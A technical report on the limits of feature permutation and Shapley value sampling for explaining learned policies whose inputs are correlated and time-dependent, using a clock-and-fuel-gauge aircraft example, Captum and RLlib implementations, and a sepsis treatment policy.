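# Limits of feature permutation and Shapley value sampling for learned policies with correlated, time-dependent inputs

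## Policies, inputs and scoring an input by replacing it

Feature permutation and Shapley value sampling estimate how much each input of a trained model matters. In both, an analyst swaps some of the input values for others, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Analysts use them on models that make one-off predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, and also on policies, the functions that choose the actions of a robot, a vehicle or a game-playing program. Policies are harder to analyze this way because their inputs tend to be correlated and to drift over time, so a swapped-in value can create a combination of inputs that the policy has never received.

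A policy maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each available action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a state as the agent's situation at one moment, described by a list of features, and an observation as the partial information available to an agent that cannot see the full state. Here, a feature, or input, means one number in the observation, such as a clock reading or a fuel level. To produce a learned policy, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a function, usually a neural network, until the function earns high rewards (reinforcement learning) or reproduces an expert's demonstrations (imitation learning).

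An episode is one run of the policy from start to finish, such as one flight or one game. At each time step the agent observes, acts and receives a numerical reward. The return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, successive rewards are multiplied by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A log is a table of the observations from these runs, with one row per time step. The visited states are the combinations of feature values that occur in the log.

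A high return is evidence that a policy works in the conditions where it was measured, but it doesn't show which inputs the policy relies on. A policy can do well by following a cue that merely accompanies the right one. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes a clear case in the video game Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. One type of agent in the study made its decisions through a readable decision tree, which compared the agent's own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, both the tree-based agents and conventional neural networks trained on the ordinary game fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight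 the parts of the screen that matter to a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent playing sensibly.

The problem is not limited to Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent on about thirty altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the altered versions were easier than the originals, but every kind of agent lost a significant part of its score. They conclude that only altering the environment can expose an agent's reliance on a shortcut. The Pong tree is a partial counterexample because its shortcut was visible before anyone altered the game, but most policies are neural networks, which nobody can read in the same way.

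The problem is starker in the platform game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Touching the coin ended the episode, so the training record would have been the same whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication and a remedy. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected it wherever it was.

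### Removing an input by replacing it

The obvious way to learn whether an input matters is to remove it and see what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) find this idea in 26 published methods and connect it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one respect.

This comparison can't be made directly with a trained policy, because the policy needs a value for every input to produce an output. The analyst therefore simulates removing an input by replacing its value. The replacement can be zero or another default, but more often it is drawn from background data, which are rows set aside for this purpose. There are two main ways to draw it. Marginal replacement ignores the values of the inputs that are kept, while conditional replacement draws only values that plausibly occur together with them.

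Covert and colleagues show that a method in this family is fully specified once its designer has also chosen which output to measure (such as a single decision or the average error over a dataset) and how to reduce the results to one number per input. Feature permutation replaces one input at a time and measures the change over the whole log. Shapley value sampling replaces inputs in many combinations and averages the effect of making each input known.

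Whatever value the analyst uses to replace an input, the choice adds something that the policy itself does not contain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a self-driving vehicle at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). They imagine two agents that both turn right when they can read the whole sign. When the direction is hidden, one agent picks a turning at random, while the other still turns right because it has seen "10 miles". The scores depend on this difference, which cannot be seen from how the agents behave when the whole sign is legible. Beechey and colleagues note that a special placeholder for "unknown" would not solve the problem either, because unless training included the placeholder, the agent has no reason to treat it as a missing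 value.

"Permutation" has two meanings in this literature. In feature permutation, it means mixing the values of one feature across the rows of the log, so that each row receives a value from some other row. In writing on Shapley values, it means the sequence in which features become known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), for instance, uses it for the order in which players join a game. In this report, "shuffle" means the mixing of values and "ordering" means the sequence of features.

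### Correlation, dependence and time

The correlation of two features is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pair follows a straight line. Dependence is broader. Two features are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities for the other, meaning that p(x₁, x₂) differs from p(x₁)p(x₂) for some pair of values. Dependent features can have zero correlation. For example, if a car turns left as often and as sharply as it turns right, its steering angle has no correlation with the size of the sideways force on the driver, although the angle largely determines the force.

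Both notions have so far been applied to numbers in the same row of the log, but inputs that depend on time are also related from one row to the next. The fuel level now is close to the fuel level a second ago, so it has high autocorrelation, the correlation of a feature with its own earlier values. Many features also drift in one direction through an episode, and two such features will correlate even if neither affects the other.

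The inputs in a policy's log are also linked through time, because the agent's actions help determine what it observes next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If its camera image includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake light is already on. This rule fits the recordings well, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, but it fails on the road. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this failure the latching problem.

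De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks. In Pong, networks with this extra input predicted the expert's held-out moves better than networks without it, but played worse. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game, where a policy given the car's past positions matched held-out demonstrations more closely than one without them, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Good agreement with a log is therefore weak evidence about which inputs a policy should use, and no evidence about inputs that never vary separately in the log.

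### The clock and the gauge

In a small example, an aircraft's policy has two inputs. The clock x₁ reads 0 early in the flight and 1 late. The fuel gauge x₂ reads 0 when the tank is full and 1 when the fuel is low. The action is how far to throttle back, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as far as possible). Fuel burns steadily and every flight starts with a full tank, so the clock and the gauge always agree in the log. Half the rows are (0, 0), half are (1, 1), and the correlation is exactly 1.

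Here are three policies that the aircraft might have learned, with their actions for every combination of inputs.

| Clock x₁ | Gauge x₂ | Share of the log | Clock-only: f = x₁ | Gauge-only: f = x₂ | Both-needed: f = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (early) | 0 (full) | half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (late) | 1 (low) | half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (late) | 0 (full) | never | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (early) | 1 (low) | never | 0 | 1 | 0 |

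Every flight begins at (0, 0), where all three policies leave the throttle alone. The aircraft therefore reaches the same next state under each policy. That state is always (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the policies agree at both, so they choose the same action at every step and produce the same flights, log and return. An inspector could not tell which policy was on board by watching the flights, however many there were.

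Judging by their formulas, a correct importance score would give all the credit to the clock for clock-only and all of it to the gauge for gauge-only. The two inputs of both-needed enter its formula in the same way, so they should presumably score the same, but it is unclear how high. Changing either input alone would cancel the throttling late in the flight but do nothing early in the flight.

These answers all come from reading the formulas. A score based only on the policies' actions in visited states would be identical for all three policies, because they act identically in those states. Any score that separates them must use their outputs at (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are implausible inputs, meaning combinations that would never or almost never occur when the policy runs. The table lists what the formulas give there. A neural network's output at such a point is an extrapolation far from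 its training data, and nothing in training made that output sensible.

An explanation also cannot be checked the way a prediction can be checked against the true label, because nobody knows what the true explanation of a model looks like (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020, *Interpretable Machine Learning*).

### Three questions behind one score

Much of the disagreement over correct scores arises because people use the same number to answer different questions.

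On one reading, an input matters if changing it, with the others fixed, can change the function's output. The gauge then has no importance in the clock-only policy, however well it tracks the clock. Chen and colleagues call such scores "true to the model" and recommend them for people such as a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what drove the bank's decision. They trained a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features by score and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from marginal replacement than when they came from conditional replacement. The test suits the question, but it measures only the model's prediction, not whether the applicant would repay.

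Someone might instead want to know what information the behaviour reflects. If the policy uses only the clock, an observer who sees only the gauge can still predict every action perfectly, so by this standard the gauge is as informative as the clock. Scores of this kind, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data", can give credit to an input that the function never uses. In one of their examples, a model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and body mass index still received credit under conditional replacement because it correlates with those features. That credit looks like an error to someone debugging the model, but it is useful to someone checking whether the model relies on a sensitive attribute through its correlates. Conditional replacement also did better when Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000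 and tried to recover the 40 from the scores. They conclude that the right choice depends on the application. The clock and gauge example supports this, because the policy never uses the gauge and yet the gauge is fully informative about its actions.

The remaining question, a causal one, is what would happen in the world if an input really changed. Molnar and colleagues give the example of wet ground, which helps predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, although wetting the ground does not cause rain. In the driving case, de Haan and colleagues propose setting the brake light on or off and observing the expert, whose braking would not change. Hiding the Pong opponent also changed the game itself, and the researchers let the episodes continue to see how the score was affected.

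The effect of changing the aircraft's fuel gauge depends on whether only the reading changes or the fuel level changes too. Suppose the gauge sticks at "low" while the tank is full. A clock-only policy carries on as before, but a gauge-only policy throttles back unnecessarily, which changes how fast the fuel burns and therefore the rest of the flight. Now suppose the tank leaks early in the flight and the gauge correctly reads "low". The clock-only policy still does not react, and the aircraft may run out of fuel. This policy ignores the gauge in both cases, but in the second the fuel level determines how the flight ends.

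## Feature permutation: shuffling one input across the log

Feature permutation gives each input one score for a whole log. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the method for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It can also be applied to policies.

1. Run the policy on every row of the log and record its outputs.
2. Shuffle the column of one feature and leave the other columns as they are.
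3. Run the policy on the altered rows.
4. Compare the new outputs with the recorded ones, row by row, and average the change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the results.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

The analyst only evaluates the policy on stored rows, so the agent takes no new actions in its environment. This takes little compute, since 47 features, 717 rows and 30 repeats need about a million evaluations. The shuffled column contains the same numbers, so its average and spread do not change. But shuffling breaks the column's link to the rest of the row, including the other features, so some altered rows may be implausible inputs.

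### From prediction errors to changes in action

Breiman scored a variable in a random forest by how much shuffling its values increased the forest's errors. Each tree in the forest trains on a random sample of the rows. For each tree, he shuffled the variable among the rows outside that sample and had the tree predict their labels. He then compared the majority prediction for each row with its true label. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their yes-or-no votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate, and a forest trained on that issue alone did about as well as one trained on all 16.

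A feature can have a high score but add little to the others. In Breiman's diabetes data, one variable had the second-highest score, but adding it to the top-scoring variable reduced the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carry some of the same information. The score describes how a finished model uses its inputs, not how well another model could do without one of them.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write Breiman's score for any measure of error. Averaged over the N rows of the data, it is

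score = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here xᵢ is row i, x̃ᵢ is the same row after the shuffle, f is the model and yᵢ is the correct answer. L is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between the answer and the prediction.

A policy's log usually has no column of correct answers. Nobody has written down the right throttle setting for each moment of each flight. The analyst can instead compare the policy's actions before and after the shuffle:

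score = (1/N) Σᵢ |f(x̃ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|

This is Breiman's formula with the policy's original actions as the correct answers and the absolute difference as the loss, which makes the second loss term zero. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for squared loss. If the model predicts perfectly, Breiman's score equals the average squared change in the model's output. Measuring changes in output without a loss function is an older idea, which *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) credits to 2016 work by Datta and colleagues.

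The version without labels cannot be used to tell good changes from bad ones. Shuffling the clock raises the score whether it makes the aircraft throttle back at a better moment or a worse one.

### Shuffling the clock and the gauge

In the aircraft's log, half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), with the clock first and the gauge second. If the log is long and the analyst shuffles the clock, each row's new clock reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the original was. The four pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are then equally common.

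| Original row | Row after the shuffle | Share of rows | Change, clock-only | Change, gauge-only | Change, both-needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns give the absolute change in the action. For clock-only, the action changes by 1 in two of the four cases, so the clock's score is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. For gauge-only, the action never changes, so the score is 0. For both-needed, the action x₁x₂ changes only when a late row receives an early clock reading, which lowers the product from 1 to 0, so the score is 1/4.

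Next the analyst restores the clock and shuffles the gauge. Half of the (0, 0) rows become (0, 1), and half of the (1, 1) rows become (1, 0). Clock-only does not change its action in either case. Gauge-only changes its action in both, and both-needed changes its action only when (1, 1) becomes (1, 0).

| Policy | Clock's score | Gauge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-only | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gauge-only | 0 | 1/2 |
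| Both-needed | 1/4 | 1/4 |

These scores match the formulas and separate the three policies. All the differences come from the implausible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which make up half of each shuffled log.

### Choices that alter the number

The example uses the absolute change, but some analysts square it, which gives more weight to large changes. Suppose shuffling one feature moves the throttle by 0.1 in every row, while shuffling another moves it by 1 in a tenth of the rows and not at all in the rest. Both have a mean absolute change of 0.1, but their mean squared changes are 0.01 and 0.1, so the second feature looks ten times as important when the changes are squared.

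Signed changes can cancel when averaged. Shuffling the clock under the clock-only policy raises the action by 1 in a quarter of the rows and lowers it by 1 in another quarter, so the average signed change is 0 even though the clock is the only input the policy uses. The average is also 0 for any policy whose output is a sum of separate functions of each input, because a shuffle only reorders the terms that one feature contributes. The both-needed policy has a signed score of −1/4 because its inputs interact.

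Fisher and colleagues define their version as the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before, and note that a difference would also work. When a policy is compared with its own actions, the loss before shuffling is zero, so only the difference can be used.

Discrete actions, such as "left" and "right", have no natural distance between them. One solution is to count the share of rows in which the chosen action changes, and another is to measure how far the action probabilities move. These measures can give very different results. If the probability of "left" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the policy's preferred action stays the same, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it. A related problem arises in classification. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler abandoned the misclassification rate in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables, and recommended the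 margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the others.

The number of repeats matters most when the log is short. In a log with four rows, two of them (0, 0) and two (1, 1), a random shuffle leaves every clock reading unchanged with probability 1/6, changes two with probability 2/3 and changes all four with probability 1/6. A single shuffle can give the clock-only policy a clock score of 0, 1/2 or 1, although the average over many shuffles is 1/2. The worked example in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* uses 30 shuffles and lists only the features whose mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero. *PerturbationImportance*, a component of an R package, also uses 30 by default.

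Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness of shuffling by combining each row with the feature's value from every other row. For a log of N rows, that takes N(N − 1) evaluations per feature, or 999,000 when N is 1,000. When this requires too much computation, they suggest splitting the data in half and exchanging the feature's values between the halves. Neither approach, nor any number of repeated shuffles, makes up for a log with too few flights, because all of them reuse the same rows.

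Analysts can also shuffle several features as a group, so that each row receives all of the group's values from the same donor row. If they shuffle the clock and the gauge together, every altered row is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and half the rows switch from one to the other. The pair then scores 1/2 under all three policies. Shuffling the pair avoids implausible inputs in this example, but the score cannot show which of the two inputs a policy uses.

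### What Captum and RLlib compute

*Feature Permutation* in Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, shuffles a feature across a batch of rows and subtracts the new output from the original. The user supplies the function that produces the output. If that function returns the model's error, an important feature tends to get a negative score, the reverse of Breiman's convention. The function can also return the model's raw output, but according to the documentation this "may or may not provide a meaningful attribution".

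If the function returns one number per row, such as the throttle setting, Captum returns a signed change for each row. Averaging these over the log gives the clock-only policy a clock score of 0, for the reason above. To get a mean absolute change, the user must take absolute values before averaging or have the supplied function compute them. The second option is safer with several repeats, because Captum averages the signed changes across shuffles before returning them.

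The default is a single shuffle. Captum's source code redraws any shuffle that leaves all the rows in their original order. Users can also group features. Grouped features in the same input array share one shuffle, but if a group spans two arrays, the code draws a separate shuffle for each, which breaks the link between the two arrays' features that the grouping was meant to keep.

RLlib, a reinforcement learning library, has an estimator for policies. One version of its code computes the policy's actions for a batch of observations with random exploration switched off. It then shuffles one feature in a fresh copy of the batch, computes the actions again and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of actions. On the aircraft's log, this gives the scores worked out above, apart from the noise that comes from shuffling only once, which is again the default.

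However, the estimator treats discrete actions as numbers. A switch from action 0 to action 4 counts four times as much as a switch from action 0 to action 1, even if the numbering is arbitrary. Renumbering the actions could therefore change the ranking of the features without changing the policy's behaviour. In the same version of the code, the estimator accepts a custom shuffling function but calls the default one anyway, so an analyst who supplied a function that shuffles only within blocks of time would get an ordinary shuffle.

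### Sensitivity and spread

For a linear policy, it is possible to work out exactly what the squared version of the score measures. Suppose that the action is f(x) = a + bx + (terms for the other features), where x is the feature to shuffle. If a row's value changes from x to x′, all the other terms cancel and the action changes by b(x′ − x). The average squared change is therefore

E[b²(x′ − x)²] = b²(E[x′²] − 2E[x′x] + E[x²])

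where E stands for the average over rows and shuffles. Shuffling does not alter the column's distribution, so E[x′²] = E[x²]. In a long log x′ is independent of x, so E[x′x] = E[x]². This leaves

2b²(E[x²] − E[x]²) = 2b² Var(x)

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) derives this result for Breiman's score when the variables are jointly normal. It also shows that when the true relationship is a sum of separate functions fⱼ(xⱼ), the score of feature j is 2 Var(fⱼ(xⱼ)). Hooker and Mentch show that for finite data and a linear model fitted by least squares, the total change in squared loss, averaged over all shuffles, is 2b² Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the feature's mean.

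The clock-only policy is linear with b = 1. The clock is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, so its variance is 1/4 and the formula gives 2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/2. This matches the table because squaring doesn't alter changes of 0 or 1. The both-needed policy multiplies its inputs, so the formula does not apply to it.

The score thus depends on both the policy's sensitivity to the feature (b²) and the feature's spread in the log (Var(x)), but only the sensitivity is a property of the policy. If only a tenth of the rows in a new log had late readings, the clock's variance would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.18, even though the policy was the same. Changing the feature's units doesn't affect the score, because the changes in b and the spread cancel. Using absolute instead of squared changes still mixes sensitivity with spread, because the score becomes |b| times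 the average distance between two random readings.

This matters most for rare events. A fire warning that is on in one row out of 1,000 and has the same coefficient as the clock, b = 1, would score 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, 250 times smaller than the clock's original score. An analyst who read the scores as sensitivities would conclude that the policy almost ignores the warning.

### A sepsis policy

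*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies feature permutation to a policy that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy acts in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The benchmark has 716 clinical states, each representing a cluster of similar patient conditions, and one artificial starting state. The policy receives 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory values and recent doses, and chooses one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

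COOL-MC connects learned policies to a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of events in a mathematical model. Gross used the model checker to find the best possible survival probability in the benchmark, 0.8751, and the worst, 0.633. He then trained a neural network to copy an optimal policy and refined it with reinforcement learning, while a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal action during training. The finished policy reached the best possible survival probability.

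For feature permutation, Gross shuffled the values of one feature across the observations, kept the other 46 fixed and measured the change in the policy's choice of action. He ranked the features this way for each state and labelled the state with the highest-ranking one. In 93.4% of states that feature was input_4hourly, the total intravenous fluid given in the previous four hours. Using these labels, the model checker calculated a probability of 1 that a patient reaches a state where input_4hourly ranks first.

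Gross compared this with feature pruning, which sets to zero all the weights connecting one input to the first layer. This has the same effect on the output as feeding the network a zero for that feature in every state. He then used the model checker to recompute the survival probability under the pruned policy. Pruning input_4hourly reduced the survival probability the most.

Permutation replaces a feature's values with those from other observations and measures how the policy's choices in given states change. Pruning sets the feature to zero for the whole course of treatment and measures the change in survival, which includes the effects of altered doses on the patient's later states. A feature that only shifted the policy between equally good treatments could rank high under permutation and low under pruning. Because input_4hourly ranked first under both, its rank is unlikely to be an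 accident of either method.

Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. He warns that such a rule could fail where dosing history and clinical state are less closely related than in the benchmark. Such a policy would resemble the driving network that brakes because its brake light is already on.

There is good evidence that the policy relies strongly on past doses, but it does not establish that the policy neglects the patient's condition. The ranking does not show by how much the top feature leads, and dozens of clinical measurements with small individual scores could still have a large effect together. The figure of 93.4% counts every state equally, however few patients reach it. The probability of 1 adds little, since a single such state anywhere in a patient's treatment satisfies the condition.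 Shuffling past doses also pairs them with patients who would not have received them, and the policy's choices for those pairings affect the ranking. Shuffling all the clinical measurements as one group, and comparing the result with the score for past doses, would test Gross's conclusion more directly.

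## Shapley value sampling: revealing inputs in random order

Replacing one input at a time can miss inputs that stand in for each other. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one value is 1. Hiding either value doesn't change the result, because the other is still 1. Testing each value separately therefore makes both seem irrelevant, although together they determine the result. Shuffling inputs in groups can expose the problem, but the analyst has to know which groups to try. Shapley value sampling avoids that choice by measuring each input's effect alongside many sets of other inputs. It also works on one state at a time, so it can explain a single action as well as a whole log.

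### Dividing a payoff among players

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set ∅ and the full set N. The characteristic function v gives the payoff v(S) that each coalition S would achieve.

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-member parliament. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. A coalition's payoff is 1 if it can pass the vote and 0 if it can't. No party can pass it alone, but any two can. Suppose the parties join one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in payoff when it joins. The second party to join always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six orderings, so its average credit, which is its Shapley value,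 is 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

For n players, the Shapley value of player i is the average of these changes over all n! orderings:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here the sum runs over the orderings, and P is the set of players who come before i. Many orderings put the same players before i and so contribute the same change. If S is that set, its members can arrive in |S|! different sequences, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Collecting the repeated terms gives the other standard form, a weighted sum over coalitions:

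φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. With two players there are two such coalitions, the empty one and the one containing just the other player, and each has weight 1/2.

### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his value is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' credits add up to the difference between the payoff with everyone and the payoff with no one. In symbols, Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
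- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are the credits. In symbols, φᵢ(αu + βv) = αφᵢ(u) + βφᵢ(v).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit. In symbols, φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets no credit. In symbols, φᵢ(v) = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i.

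Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Giving every player an equal share of v(N) − v(∅) satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it also gives a share to players who add nothing.

To apply the Shapley value to a policy, the analyst treats the features of one state as the players. The payoff v(S) is the policy's output when only the features in S are known. The analyst still has to choose how to replace the unknown features, because the axioms don't settle that. This is the main point of *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020), which shows that published methods define v differently and give very different scores for the same model, although each can be presented as the unique solution for its own v. The axioms also apply to v rather than to the policy, so an input that the policy never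 uses satisfies the nullity condition under marginal replacement but may not under conditional replacement.

### The clock and the gauge at (1, 1)

With marginal replacement from N background rows, the characteristic function is

v(S) = (1/N) Σ f(x_S, z_rest)

where f is the policy, x_S holds the known features' values in the state x, and z_rest holds a background row's values for the others.

In the aircraft example, the state to be explained is (1, 1), late in the flight with low fuel, and the log is the background data. If neither input is known, the policy runs on unaltered log rows, and the average output is 1/2 for all three policies. If only the clock is known, it stays at 1 while the gauge comes from the log, so half the rows are (1, 0) and half are (1, 1). If only the gauge is known, half the rows are (0, 1) and half are (1, 1).

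| Known features | Clock-only | Gauge-only | Both-needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clock | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Gauge | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For clock-only, revealing the clock raises the output from 1/2 to 1 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Revealing the gauge never changes the output, so its value is 0. For both-needed, revealing the clock first changes nothing, while revealing it second raises the output by 1/2. The clock's value is therefore (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4, and the same calculation gives the gauge 1/4. For gauge-only, the clock's value is 0 and the gauge's is 1/2, the reverse of clock-only.

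Under each policy the two values add up to 1/2, as efficiency requires. That total depends only on the policy's outputs in visited states, because v(∅) averages over real log rows and v(N) is the action at (1, 1). The split between clock and gauge also depends on the policy's outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), two states that never occur.

For discrete actions, Beechey and colleagues define a separate game for each action, with the action's probability as the payoff. In their road-sign example, when the agent uses only the direction, the direction gets a value of 0.5 for turning right and the distance gets 0. For the agent that would also turn right on the distance alone, each feature gets 0.25. The values for turning left are the negatives of these, because as one turn becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely.

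### The sampling algorithm

Computing every coalition's payoff soon becomes impractical, because n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead estimate the Shapley values from random orderings and random background rows:

1. Choose the state x to explain.
2. Draw a random ordering of the features.
3. Draw a random background row and run the policy on it.
4. Change the first feature in the ordering to its value in x, run the policy again and credit the feature with the change in output.
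5. Do the same for each later feature, leaving the revealed ones at their values in x, until the row is identical to x.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new orderings and rows, and average each feature's credits.

The steps above credit all the features in one pass, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version estimates one feature at a time. It draws an ordering and a row, builds two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, and runs the policy on both. The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the trade-off. A full pass needs about half as many runs, since the output after one feature is the starting point for the next, and its credits always add up to the total change in output. Estimating features separately lets the analyst use more runs on those with the most variable credits. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014)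 tested this adaptive scheme on many combinations of models and datasets in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* and found that it reduced the error for a given number of samples.

For the both-needed policy at (1, 1), these are all the passes that can occur:

| Ordering | Background row | Inputs to the policy | Outputs | Clock's credit | Gauge's credit | Probability |
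|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, gauge | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Gauge, clock | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Either | (1, 1) | (1, 1) throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The clock's credit averages 1/4 over the three lines of the table, although no single pass gives that value. For any policy, every combination of ordering and background row is equally likely, so a feature's expected credit is its average over all combinations. This average is the Shapley formula with v(S) written out as a mean over background rows, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the Shapley value on average.

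The error depends on how much the credits vary between passes. If their variance is σ², the average of m independent credits has variance σ²/m and a standard error of σ/√m, so halving the standard error takes four times as many passes. The clock's credit in the table is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so σ² = 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and σ is about 0.43. The standard error is about 0.09 with 25 passes, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 400.

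### A million coalitions or 4,000 calls

With 20 features, an exact calculation must evaluate 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions. Sampling 200 orderings with one fixed baseline row takes 4,001 policy calls, one for the baseline and 20 for each ordering, which is the number Captum makes. Using a fresh background row for each ordering raises the total to 200 × 21 = 4,200. The exact calculation must instead average each coalition's payoff over all the background rows, which takes about a billion calls with 1,000 rows.

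Sampling only estimates the exact Shapley values, and 200 orderings may not be enough for an accurate estimate. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that, for outputs between 0 and 1, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value. This worst-case figure assumes a variance of 1 and does not depend on the number of features. In their 2010 experiments on 23 datasets, the highest variance for any feature was 0.44. With 200 orderings and the worst-case variance, the standard error would be 0.07, which is small enough to identify a dominant input but too large to rank several similar ones.

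Captum also has an exact version, which goes through every ordering and makes n × n! calls. For six features that is 4,320 calls, although there are only 64 coalitions. The documentation recommends it only when there are very few features, for example fewer than seven.

### A fixed baseline or background data

Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* starts every ordering from a baseline, which is zero for every input unless the user supplies another. The payoff v(S) is then a single output, with the known features at their values in x and the rest at their baseline values.

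For the aircraft, this default is a visited state, since (0, 0) means early in the flight with a full tank. But that depends on how the designers coded the gauge. Suppose the gauge reads 1 for a full tank and 0 for low fuel, and the policies' formulas are adjusted so that their behavior stays the same. Then (0, 0) means early in the flight with low fuel, which never occurs.

| Policy, explained late in the flight with low fuel | Baseline early, full tank: clock and gauge | Baseline early, low fuel: clock and gauge |
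|---|---|---|
| Clock-only | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Gauge-only | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Both-needed | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

The gauge gets no credit in the last column because its baseline value equals its value in the explained state, so revealing it changes nothing. As a result, the both-needed policy looks the same as the clock-only policy, and the gauge-only policy appears to use neither input, even though only the coding of one input has changed.

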